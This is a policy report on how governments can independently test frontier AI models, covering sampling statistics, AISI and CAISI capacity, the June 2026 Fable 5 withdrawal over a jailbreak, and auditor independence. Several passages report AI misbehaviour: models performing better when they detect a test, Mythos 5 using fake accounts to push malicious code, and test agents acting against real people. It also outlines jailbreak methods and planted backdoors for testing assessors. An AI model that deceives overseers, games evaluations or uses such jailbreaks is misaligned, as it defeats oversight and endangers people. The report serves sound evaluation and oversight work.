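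The trials also have to be independent. If 500 trials consist of 50 questions asked ten times each, they may provide little more information about new questions than 50 trials would, and the bound could be close to 6%. Grading mistakes can also weaken the bound. If the grader misses half of all harmful answers, 500 apparently clean trials give a bound of about 1.2%.

The bound applies only to requests like those in the test. Suppose a tenth of real requests arrive in languages that the testers left out, and the safeguards fail completely in those languages. The overall failure rate is then at least 10%, however many English trials the model passes. The same problem arises if the test leaves out long conversations, uploaded files or tools that the developer adds later. A bigger sample also does not help if the model behaves better whenever it detects a test.

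The bound does not hold for adversaries, even when the test represents ordinary users, because adversaries do not send requests at random. They search for the few that work, then reuse and share them. A jailbreak might never appear in 30,000 random trials and still work every time for someone who knows it. Even an attacker with no special insight can automate repeated attempts. If each attempt has a one in 10,000 chance of success, 10,000 attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success, unless the developer blocks the account first.

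Testers are much better able to show that a danger exists than that none does. A random sample can show how often a model fails accidentally, but resistance to attack has to be reported differently, for example as "six experts failed to break it in 200 hours, using these methods". That result gives no failure rate and doesn't show what a seventh expert would find, but a successful attack is enough to refute a claim that the safeguards hold. AISI wrote in 2024 that the science was too immature for independent tests to certify a system as safe.

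### Repeating the developer's tests and watching the system in use

A government can rerun a random sample of a developer's tests that the developer did not choose, since no government has time to repeat them all. If 5% of the developer's reported results were wrong, a random sample of 60 would include at least one wrong result about 95% of the time. The testers need the original prompts, settings and full records of the model's answers, and should grade some of those answers themselves. A result may fail to repeat for innocent reasons, such as chance or a different version of the model, so the testers should ask questions before accusing anyone.

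Developers keep changing a model until shortly before release, so findings from an early version may not apply to the final one. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) records that AISI tested an early snapshot of one Anthropic model. Outside testers then gave Anthropic summaries of their findings, and Anthropic compared these with its own investigations of the snapshots and final versions. This is a sensible way to get problems fixed, but it leaves the developer to judge whether a finding still applies to the product. A government should repeat its most important tests on the version that customers will get.

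A safety claim can also become false after release. AISI recommends further testing after major updates, when a developer connects a model to new tools, and when outsiders discover better ways to use it. Governments also need to hear about incidents. California's frontier AI law relies on companies to design and disclose their own safety practices and on public bodies to verify those disclosures. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), which offers guidance on implementing the law, says the state will need to strengthen its evaluation and assessment ecosystem and ensure that it receives enough information about serious incidents.

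AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let overseers catch misbehaving AI systems are weakening. A safety case that depends on noticing misuse should therefore have an expiry date, and the developer should have to show again for each new model that its monitors work.

In October 2026, AISI said in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* that progress had outpaced several practices for managing risk and overseeing frontier systems, and that risks were now emerging earlier, during development. A company's staff and agents may use a powerful model for months before customers do, so a test just before release comes too late to protect against theft or misuse in that period. AISI said it wanted to contribute to shared standards, not to impose requirements on developers, so its guidance gives a government no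 new right to inspect a company.

GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, proposes that independent assessors work continuously at a developer, with access to its systems, staff and documents much like an employee's. This would let them examine how the company controls its own agents, which they could not learn even from a copy of the weights. They would publish detailed reports at least every quarter.

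### The minimum capacity

What a government needs depends on these tasks and varies enormously with the decision. A rough estimate is that a national tester would need 15 people to check the biological weapon claim: three biologists, four engineers who can draw out a model's abilities, four people who can attack its safeguards, two statisticians and two researchers who can interpret its activations.

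Suppose four developers each release a major model every quarter, and a full assessment takes four weeks. Sixteen assessments a year need 64 team-weeks, and one team has about 44 working weeks, so the government needs two teams, or 30 people. Similar teams for hacking and for loss of control over AI would bring the total to 90, not counting the staff who build and secure the computers. AISI, with more than 100 technical staff, is about that size. On these assumptions, its staffing is close to the minimum a country needs to check the main claims about every leading model, and faster releases would require more people.

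Computing costs depend mostly on the kind of test. At an assumed price of $5 per million tokens, 30,000 short conversations of 5,000 tokens each would cost $750. In one of its hacking experiments, AISI allowed agents 2.5 million tokens per attempt, and 30,000 such attempts would cost $375,000 at the same price. A tester that examines weights or trains models further also needs powerful computers of its own or secure access to the developer's.

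Secure facilities protect the public from harm caused by tests, as well as protecting the developer's secrets and the test questions. AISI paused its highest-risk hacking evaluations after its AI agents acted against real people. It tightened controls on internet access, began monitoring tests as they ran and redesigned some of them, and could resume most of the work by 1 October 2026. A government without staff to make such changes should not run the most dangerous tests.

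A city or small state rarely needs any of this. If it wants a chatbot to answer questions about parking permits, the harms are wrong answers and leaked personal data, and it can test for both using its own past cases. If it tests 300 varied cases and finds no serious errors, the upper bound on the serious error rate is about 1%, which may be good enough when residents can easily appeal. For claims about weapons, the city should read what a national tester has published.

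| Need | City or small state | National tester of frontier models |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | An engineer who can run tests, an official who knows the service, and a lawyer who knows the contract, possibly shared with neighbours | About 100 technical specialists, some with security clearance |
| Computing power | An ordinary commercial account | Budget for large agent tests, and its own machines for examining and training models |
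| Secure facilities | Protected storage for residents' data and test cases | Isolated test environments, live monitoring, and rooms for confidential documents |
| Legal access | Contract rights to test, see logs and get notice of changes | Power to require models, information and enough time before release |
| Freedom to publish | Permission to share results with other public bodies | Authority to publish conclusions without the developer's approval, while withholding dangerous details |

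Money cannot easily make up for a government's lack of a legal right to access AI models. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) notes that AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models and depends on their goodwill. A tester in that position may do excellent work, but it has a reason to avoid offending the companies whose next models it hopes to see.

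Freedom to publish helps smaller governments most. AISI's *Trends Report* found that some recent systems could be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks while others took experts many hours, but it does not compare named models or developers. A city choosing between two products needs to know which is easier to jailbreak. AISI has published separate assessments of some named models.

Governments can also share tools. AISI released parts of its testing software in June 2026, with a guide for users ranging from a single researcher running a first evaluation to an organisation building a whole platform. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) describes a network of ten members, including Kenya and Singapore, that has completed its first joint guidance on best practice. Sharing methods means members don't each have to start from scratch,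 but it can also lead them all to miss the same problems.

Testing is wasted if the findings go to someone who cannot act on them. The executives who launched Canada's Phoenix pay system already knew about many of its critical weaknesses. Testers of a frontier model should therefore report to an official with the authority to delay its deployment, and that official should have to give written reasons for overruling the testers.

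### Testing a vendor's model with a vendor's model

A government that runs 30,000 trials will not grade them all by hand, because at five minutes each that would take one expert 2,500 hours, or well over a year of full-time work. Testers therefore use AI models as graders, and AISI says it is typical for one frontier agent to monitor another. The best graders may come from the same few companies that the government is checking.

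Grading a model's answers with another model from the same developer brings back some of the dependence that in-house testing was supposed to remove. The grader may accept a wrong or dangerous answer for the same reason that the tested model gave it. The company could also update the grader during a study, learn the secret test questions from the requests it receives, or withdraw the service. Any of this could happen without bad faith, and the government could not easily tell whether it had affected the results.

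AISI calibrates its automatic graders against scores from human experts, which is the most important safeguard. Rechecking a random sample of answers is less effective when failures are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 answers are harmful and the grader misses 20 of them. An expert who rechecks 300 of the answers it passed has about a 45% chance of finding any of those 20. Planting 100 answers that experts already know to be harmful works better. If the grader misses 20 of the planted answers, its miss rate is probably between 13% and 29%, and the testers can correct their estimates. The planted answers have to resemble the real ones, including the subtle cases.

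Using graders from several developers makes shared mistakes less likely, though models trained on similar data may still make the same ones. For the most sensitive tests, a government can run an open-weight model on its own computers. This model may be a weaker grader than the best commercial one, but nobody outside the government can change it, switch it off or read the test questions. The government can also measure the model's errors once and rely on that measurement while the test material stays similar.

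## How much of that capacity do governments have?

By the rough estimate above, a country needs about 90 specialists to check the main safety claims about every leading model. AISI, the British institute, is the only body in the table below that clearly has that many, with more than 100 technical staff. Most of the leading developers are based in the US, where the Commerce Department runs a testing centre, CAISI. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, puts CAISI's budget at $10m a year, about an eighth of AISI's.

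| | AISI (UK) | CAISSI (US) | EU AI Office | Singapore AI Safety Institute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Budget | £66m a year | $10m a year | About €9m offered in 2025 for outside technical help | S$50m for its host research centre, from 2022 |
| Technical staff | Over 100 | – | Part of a staff of over 125 (2025) | University researchers |
| Computing power | Priority access to national machines worth over £1.5bn | – | – | – |
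| Legal access to models | None; companies volunteer | None; companies volunteer | Can demand documents and access | None; companies volunteer |
| Publication | Much research, but keeps some private | Stopped publishing evaluations in 2026 | Guidance and a code of practice | Research and test methods |
| Reporting line | Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet | Commerce Department, and informally a White House office | European Commission | A university, with government funding |

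A dash means there is no comparable official figure. If a specialist costs $250,000 a year, CAISI's whole budget would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computers. Ninety specialists would cost $22.5m a year, a small sum for a national government, so the shortage in Washington is largely a matter of choice.

The EU AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, has much stronger legal powers than the others. Under the AI Act, the Commission can demand a developer's documents, evaluate a model or appoint independent experts to do so, and require access to the model, including its source code. It can also order a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, and can fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect on 2 August 2026.

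However, the Act doesn't require the Commission's approval before a release, so a dangerous model could reach the public before the office had looked at it. Many of the office's staff are lawyers, economists and policy specialists. In 2025 it invited firms to bid for contracts to help it model risks and build tests in areas such as biological weapons and hacking. The office can demand access that AISI has to request, but it relies on contractors for some of the skill needed to use that access.

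Singapore spent less by giving the job to an existing research centre at Nanyang Technological University. This arrangement suits a small state that wants to improve and share test methods, but it gives the government no power over a developer that declines to take part.

### Hiring from the companies under test

AISI grew out of a meeting with the companies it now tests. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind told Rishi Sunak, then prime minister, in Downing Street that AI's abilities were accelerating. He announced the institute that November. "Companies can't be left to mark their own homework," he says in The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026).

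Several of the institute's leaders came from those companies. Jade Leung, its chief technology officer, used to lead OpenAI's governance team and has advised the prime minister on AI. Its chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and research director, Chris Summerfield, have between them led teams at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Others came from universities and the intelligence services.

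AISI staff other than senior leaders can earn up to £145,000 a year, and many turned down pay packages worth millions at AI companies. Paying 100 specialists the maximum would cost £14.5m, less than a quarter of the institute's budget. AISI could probably afford to pay its scarcest experts more, so the cap seems to result from a choice about civil service pay rather than a shortage of money.

Ian Hogarth, who chairs AISI, was an early investor in Anthropic and sold his stake after he joined the institute. According to the New York Times, Anthropic was worth about $4bn at the beginning of 2023 and, as of mid-2026, could soon be worth $900bn. New investors would have diluted Hogarth's share, but he still gave up a great deal of money. The sale ended his personal conflict of interest, but the institute still depends on Anthropic for access to its models.

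It is unclear how much access AISI has to companies' methods. AISI says its work with companies gives it "privileged access to their development approaches", but the New York Times reports that its researchers do not receive information about how leading models are trained. Both statements could be true if companies explain some of their methods but withhold the details. Without those details, AISI would find it harder to judge whether a model behaves well because of its training or because it has detected that it is being tested.

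Voluntary access has still produced valuable work. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes giving US and UK government testers several early versions of the filters that protect its models. The testers found a range of weaknesses before and after release, and Anthropic used the findings to strengthen the filters. In April 2026, Anthropic announced its Mythos model but withheld it from the public because of its hacking abilities. The UK's AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive the model for safety testing, and it published its findings within six days.

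AISI has not simply adopted the companies' conclusions either. During one of its tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. AISI and Anthropic both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026). But they disagreed about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognised the test. Improved training would be reassuring, but if the models recognised the test, their good results might not carry over to real use. A government that heard only from Anthropic might never have learned of the dispute.

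### AISI moves to the centre of government

In July 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, reorganised how the government handles AI. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) announced that AISI would move from the science department to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. That office also houses a new AI Taskforce, which directs the government's AI strategy and leads AI adoption across the public sector. Patrick Vallance, a former chief scientific adviser, chairs the taskforce and reports directly to the prime minister. Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, leads it and attends Cabinet.

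The announcement put AISI and the taskforce in the same office, without placing AISI under the taskforce. This could help AISI get its warnings more quickly to someone who can act on them. It also puts AISI next to a team whose success depends partly on how much AI the government uses. If AISI found a serious flaw in a model a month before the taskforce planned to install it in job centres, the prime minister would hear about the flaw quickly, but also about the drawbacks of a delay. AISI could protect itself by agreeing in advance when it will publish its findings, so that nobody has to decide this during an argument about a particular model.

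### The model that AISI did not get

Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving it to AISI first, though American organisations did receive access. *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* (Kelly, 2026) reports that this was the first time the company had left the institute out of its pre-release testing. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) reports that by 25 September Anthropic had declined to submit a model for the second time in a month.

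Anthropic said in its launch announcement that Mythos 5.1 was available only to a set of US organisations and that it was working with the US government to give more partners access "as quickly as possible". *Anthropic did not submit Mythos 5.1 to UK AI Security Institute* (Jones, 2026) quotes the Cabinet Office's reply that AISI "continues to collaborate closely" with Anthropic and other companies. Semafor reported fears in Britain that the US government would become the only reviewer of frontier models (Ruberry, 2026, *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns*).

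Politico gave a fuller explanation on 24 September, reporting that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep new models from AISI until US officials had tested them. Stan (2026), in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*, reports that the request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director and that a British official confirmed it. An American official said that the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that the policy applied to every new frontier model "because they're American companies".

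AISI had nevertheless tested OpenAI's Astra model at the beginning of September, around the time of its release. This would fit the policy if American officials had already finished with Astra. Otherwise, the policy was less uniform than the official suggested. Anthropic declined to comment to Politico, and there is no public evidence that it had its own reasons for avoiding AISI's scrutiny. From what is known, it withheld its model from AISI mainly because the American government had asked it to.

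On 12 October Narayan said AISI would keep its early access after all. He told Bloomberg he was "very confident" that Britain could test the latest models, but added that a country relying on somebody else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*). A British law requiring companies to share their models would help only in part. It could ban the sale of untested models in Britain, but American companies would still have to obey American export orders.

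### The American centre loses its leader and its voice

CAISI's leadership has been unstable since April 2026, when the administration removed Collin Burns within days of choosing him. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned after three months. According to Axios, a Commerce Department official said that Fall's appointment had always been temporary and that the department expected to announce a new director within weeks. In early November the centre still had no permanent leader. Arvind Raman, who heads its parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), was running both.

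The centre also stopped publishing its evaluations of AI models. Officials reportedly told it to do so in June, a few days after President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75*. Members of Congress began asking for an explanation in August. Results about dangerous hacking abilities may need to stay secret, but stopping all publication hides results that would help an ordinary buyer, such as how easily users can get round a model's safeguards.

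When the centre doesn't publish, the public may hear its conclusions only from the companies it tests. In the summer the centre examined new safeguards on two Anthropic models. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* reports that, according to Anthropic, the centre's researchers called the safeguards "extraordinarily strong". The quotation may well be accurate, but readers could not see which attacks the researchers had tried, how long they had spent, or what else they had concluded. Anthropic chose what to quote from the government's testing, which is a small example of information capture by selection.

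In November the Associated Press reported that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to a White House office. Its sources were two former officials who spoke anonymously. Critics fear that political staff could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money.

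OpenAI has also asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. A company that expects outside testing might prefer a competent federal tester to a slow or confused one, and a favourable result from a respected tester would help it sell its models. The request can still be good advice, but a centre that owed its growth to OpenAI's lobbying might later become reluctant to criticise the company. Congress can reduce that risk by funding the centre for several years at a time, with no money from developers.

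### Executive Order 14409

*Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026), which Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the main role in judging frontier models to the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects secret government networks. The order required agencies to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director, after consulting other officials, decides which models score highly enough to count as "covered frontier models".

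The order also asked for a voluntary framework within 60 days. Under this framework, a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access to it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners", and work with officials to choose those partners. The order says that its section on the framework does not authorise a mandatory licence for releasing AI models.

BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a lobbying firm's note, says that a draft from May would have allowed the government up to 90 days. Some in the industry had pushed for 14. The final figure was 30, much closer to the industry's number than to the draft's. This does not prove capture, because AISI estimates that a full assessment takes several weeks, which fits within 30 days, and a longer delay would also keep useful models from people defending computer networks.

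The classified test covers only hacking, so a model would not qualify as a covered model on the ground that it could help someone build a biological weapon or tended to escape its operators' control. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) adds that the order relied on existing budgets and left it unclear which organisations should do some of the technical work. The report also warns that developers could decline to take part, and that collecting sensitive details about models in federal systems would give attackers a target.

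The administration finished the framework by its August deadline but would not publish it, according to *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026). CBS News (2026) found it still unpublished in September. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders did not know which models the framework covered, who had seen it, or whether it stopped companies from sharing models with other governments. The last question mattered most to AISI.

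*The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026), also by Conner, argues that the framework is voluntary "in name only". Its main example is GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released only to a small group of partners on 26 June, at the government's request. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a wider launch. OpenAI agreed to the limited release two weeks after the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models, so it had good reason to think that refusing would have serious consequences.

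The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) makes the more technical objection that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert in a position to catch mistakes. If the NSA's test overstated a model's abilities because the training data included several of the test's tasks, the model might count as covered when it should not, and nobody outside a small group of officials would have the information to object.

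Some secrecy is reasonable, because a developer that knew the questions could tune a model to score below the threshold. The government could keep the questions secret and still let another body with security clearance check them and rerun a sample of the results. Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* would instead have the Commerce Department's centre lead evaluation. That would put civilian experts in charge, but the centre would struggle to do the job on its present budget, and it has its own problems with secrecy.

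### What evidence lay behind the June 2026 withdrawal?

Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June 2026. It was a general-purpose version of Mythos 5 with safeguards meant to block help with hacking. Only a limited group received Mythos 5 itself. A source close to the company told Axios that Anthropic had notified the government about the release several times and that the government had not objected. Within three days of the release, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw both models.

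Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon gave administration officials a report showing how its researchers had got round Fable's safeguards. At least five other companies called officials that evening or the next morning. Anthropic says that at 1 pm on Friday the government gave it 90 minutes to take the models down because of an unspecified national security threat. A letter from the Commerce Department followed at 5.21 pm, barring all foreign nationals from using the models. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality quickly, so it cut off everybody.

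Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that the government was probably relying on a power to impose export controls on a company by letter, with immediate effect. The government had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but had never used export controls to restrict access to an AI model. Rozenshtein thought the legal authority was plausible and the facts "murky".

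The two sides agree that someone found a way round the safeguards but disagree about how serious it was. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the technique could make a cyber weapon work. According to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* (2026), officials believed the technique unlocked the full hacking abilities of the more advanced model and that Anthropic had dismissed their concerns. A source close to Anthropic denied this and said the company had never refused to fix a problem.

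Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the government had given the company only verbal evidence. Anthropic understood the jailbreak technique to consist mainly of asking the model to read a particular body of code and fix its flaws. It had seen the technique reveal a few minor, known weaknesses, which it said other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could also find. Anthropic had claimed that no tester had found a universal jailbreak, not that its safeguards were perfect, so a narrow jailbreak did not contradict its claim.

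Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security, is the one outsider known to have read Amazon's report. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with it, because the researchers had asked questions that any defender of a computer network would ask. She got the report from Anthropic, which had an obvious interest in finding a sympathetic reader, but her reasoning does not depend on who gave it to her. She could not judge any secret evidence the government had. Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026) mentions a reported suspicion that people in China had gained access to Mythos, though the basis for it was unclear. Anthropic said the White House had not raised this suspicion with the company.

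A capable government tester could have settled much of the dispute by giving the same code to Fable with the jailbreak, to Fable without it, and to GPT-5.5, then having experts compare the flaws each one found. If only the jailbroken Fable had found serious new weaknesses, the government would have had a strong case for urgent action. If all three had found the same minor ones, withdrawing Fable would have achieved little. A small team might do this in a day or two. No public account of the episode describes the government running such a test before it issued the order.

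Vendors therefore supplied the main known evidence for blocking a model, just as they usually supply the evidence for approving one. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic and sells it computing power, so it stood to lose money from the withdrawal, which makes its warning more credible. But Amazon also sells its own AI models and has large government contracts. Fortune (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, spoke by phone with the Treasury secretary before the administration contacted Anthropic. Nobody has publicly named the five other companies, so outsiders cannot tell which compete with Anthropic.

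The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and the models returned the next day (Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026)). The centre tested the new safeguards before that decision, so the government did eventually use its own experts. R Street's *The Fable Fiasco* argues that the June order gave Anthropic even less process than the voluntary framework would have. The government's best defence is that a real emergency may leave no time for a long inquiry. In that case, it could impose a restriction for a few days, test the claim, and publish its reasons before extending the restriction.

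### Two kinds of independence

A tester is independent of vendors if it can obtain a model, examine it and report what it finds without needing the developer's goodwill. It is independent of politicians if they cannot stop a test, suppress the results or dismiss its director over unwelcome findings. A tester can have either kind of independence without the other.

The NSA has its own money, experts and secret intelligence, so it depends less on AI companies than most agencies do. But its director serves at the president's pleasure and its test is secret, so an official who wanted to punish or spare a company would face few outside checks. AISI is more open. It publishes a good deal and has disagreed publicly with a developer, but it needs companies to volunteer their models. CAISI is vulnerable to both companies and political pressure, because it relies on voluntary agreements and the administration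 has changed its leaders and stopped its reports.

The September dispute shows that political pressure can also come through a vendor. American officials could keep Mythos 5.1 from British testers by asking Anthropic not to share it, even though no British minister had told AISI not to test the model and Anthropic may have been willing to share it.

Measures that protect a government tester from vendors' influence may let politicians treat companies unfairly. If AISI had a legal power to demand models and block releases, it would not have to rely on companies' goodwill, but a minister could misuse that power. Conner imagines a president who holds back one company's model while approving a rival's in which his family has invested. He wants Congress to let the executive restrict models temporarily, subject to disclosure and court review. Anthropic also says that governments should be able to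 block unsafe releases through a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Anthropic wrote this on the day the government forced it to withdraw two models, but the same process would also protect the public from an official who wanted to approve a dangerous model.

A government could protect a tester from politicians by appointing the tester's director for a fixed term and requiring the tester to publish its results after a set delay. These rules cost very little, but they would not help a tester that had no access to the model, so a government needs to deal with both political interference and lack of access.

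### Three proposals in Congress

Three proposals would give the US government more authority over frontier models. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), each would create a regulator within the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. They would not override stronger state laws, and none had become law by 4 December 2026.

| Proposal | Staff and access | Power over developers | Status |
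|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan, House) | New regulator; evaluations | Can block dangerous models, but sets no binding federal safety standards | Revised bill |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff, Senate) | New regulator; evaluations before release | Developers need approval to release an advanced model | Proposed |
| SAFE AI Act | New regulator; government evaluators inside AI companies | Liability for models' unintended actions against third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | Discussion draft with one Republican backer |

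The MONITOR Act would change the developer's incentives most directly. At present, a company can release a model while officials are still waiting for information. If it needed approval first, withholding evidence would delay its own product. But the regulator would have to assess every advanced model, and with too few staff it would either hold up safe models or approve dangerous ones on the developer's word.

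Under the FRONTIER Act, officials would decide whether a model was dangerous without a binding federal standard. This would give them flexibility in a field that changes every few months. It would also make their decisions harder to predict and easier for companies or politicians to influence, unless the regulator published its own criteria and followed them.

Evaluators working inside AI companies, as the SAFE AI Act proposes, could see how a developer supervises a model long before its release. But they would also work alongside the developer's staff every day, and Kwak's work on cultural capture suggests that some would gradually adopt the company's outlook. Bank supervisors face a similar problem. The regulator could move evaluators between companies every year or so and have colleagues who had never worked at the company review their conclusions.

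A law that creates a regulator does not guarantee the money to staff it, because Congress sets agencies' budgets separately. The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and members of the next one would have to reintroduce any bill that had not passed by then. The bill would also need the president's signature, or a two-thirds majority in both houses to override a veto. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start 18 months after it became law, so if it passed in mid-2027 they would begin around the end of 2028. By comparison, Anthropic released three versions of Mythos between April and September 2026.

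## Can outside assessors supply the independence governments lack?

A government that cannot hire enough testers might rely on assessors from outside both the government and the developer. SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic have agreed with the White House to hire external auditors by 31 December 2026. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports that the pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish. The companies have until 31 January to adopt minimum internal standards for their safety controls. An auditor could therefore start work before those standards exist, and then check the company against rules the company wrote for itself.

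The pledges build on an accord from September. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the accord does not define who may assess a developer, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai's firm sells AI assessments and could gain from stricter rules, but the gap is real. Such an agreement would not stop a developer from hiring the firm that designed its safety controls to audit them.

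An assessor's independence depends mostly on who selects it, who pays it, who sees its results and who can dismiss it.

| Assessor | Who selects it | Who pays | Who sees the results | Who can dismiss it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm hired by the developer | The developer | The developer | The developer, and others if it agrees | The developer |
| Firm assigned from a common pool | A neutral body | All developers through fees, or the state | The neutral body and the regulator | The neutral body |
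| Non-profit evaluator | Usually the developer and evaluator by agreement | Mostly donors | The public, within the limits of the agreement | Nobody directly, but the developer can refuse access next time |
| Federally funded research centre | A government agency | Taxpayers | The agency, and others if it agrees | The agency |

Non-profit evaluators avoid the most obvious conflict of interest. METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, says it has not taken payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access and computing credits. But it still needs their cooperation. METR disclosed in its August 2025 report on GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to review and approve the report. This review can protect trade secrets, but it also gives the developer some control over what officials read.

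### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether changing these arrangements makes assessors more honest comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year study conducted with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, Gujarat's High Court had required highly polluting plants to hire a private auditor, who measured emissions three times a year and reported to the regulator.

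The system already had safeguards. The regulator recertified audit teams every two years and could decertify any that filed false reports. No firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. Yet plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper one at a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000. Some auditors apparently reported measurements they had not taken.

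The experiment covered 473 plants in and around Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers randomly chose about half for a new system and left the rest under the old one. Under the new system:

- the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another
- a central fund, raised for the study, paid a flat 45,000 rupees per audit in the first year
- engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning
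- in the second year, auditors earned between 35,000 and 52,500 rupees, depending on how closely their readings matched these back-checks.

Towards the end, the same colleges made unannounced checks at a sample of plants under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants met the limit for airborne particles, but the colleges found that 59% exceeded it. Suspiciously, 73% of the auditors' readings fell between three quarters of the limit and the limit itself, compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported 29% of readings as compliant.

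The new system cut such false reports by about 80%, to a rate of roughly 5%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more pollution where the new rules applied, so the improvement did not come from replacing dishonest firms with honest ones. Some false reporting continued, since auditors under the new system still placed 39% of particle readings just below the limit, while the colleges found only 14% of readings there.

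Plants with the new auditors also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average emissions were 0.21 standard deviations lower than those of the other plants. A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary. For one common measure of water pollution it was 203 milligrams per litre, and a fifth of that is about 41, which is more than the legal limit of 30. The reduction was mainly in water pollution and came mainly from the dirtiest plants, which faced the harshest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

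The emissions result is less certain than the one on false reports. A few plants under the old system had extremely high readings, and capping these reduces the estimated effect to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue that the readings were genuine, because the same plants had histories of violations and high levels of other pollutants.

The researchers introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment cannot show how much each one contributed. But reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. The changes also support each other, because random assignment achieves little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of the work, and a higher fee achieves little if the plant can still look for a lenient auditor.

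### What carries over to AI

AI assessors hired by developers have the same motive to please their clients as the Gujarati auditors had. They may also face the same pressure on price. In Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026), an auditor argues that credible rules would keep careless auditors from undercutting careful ones. The auditor has a stake in this argument, but the prices in Gujarat support it. A government could ask every AI assessor to publish its fee and the hours its experts worked, since a very cheap audit is a warning sign.

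Back-checks would be harder to copy for AI. The colleges could return to a chimney within days, use the same instruments and compare the reading with a fixed legal limit. A government can keep a fixed version of a model and rerun an assessor's tests on it, but this shows only whether the assessor reported those tests honestly. Even an honest, independent assessor may use tests that miss a rare failure, an attack nobody has invented yet or a model that behaves better when it detects a test. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) adds that it is notoriously difficult to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want them to.

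A regulator could check for this by planting flaws. Duflo and colleagues cite a theoretical paper by David Rahman in which an employer secretly changes something and sees whether its inspector reports the change. For AI, a government could train a hidden dangerous behaviour into an open-weight model and give it to assessors as if it were an ordinary assignment. Suppose a careful assessor finds 90% of such flaws and a careless one finds 30%. If assessors had to find at least four out of five planted flaws to pass, the careful one would pass 92% of the time and the careless one 3%. The method works only for the kinds of flaw the government thinks to plant.

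Random rechecks are also less reliable when there are few assessments. If a Gujarati auditor invented ten readings, there was about an 89% chance that the colleges would check at least one of them. If an AI assessor does four large assessments a year and the government repeats each with a 20% probability, there is a 41% chance that it repeats none of them. The government would do better to recheck part of every assessment.

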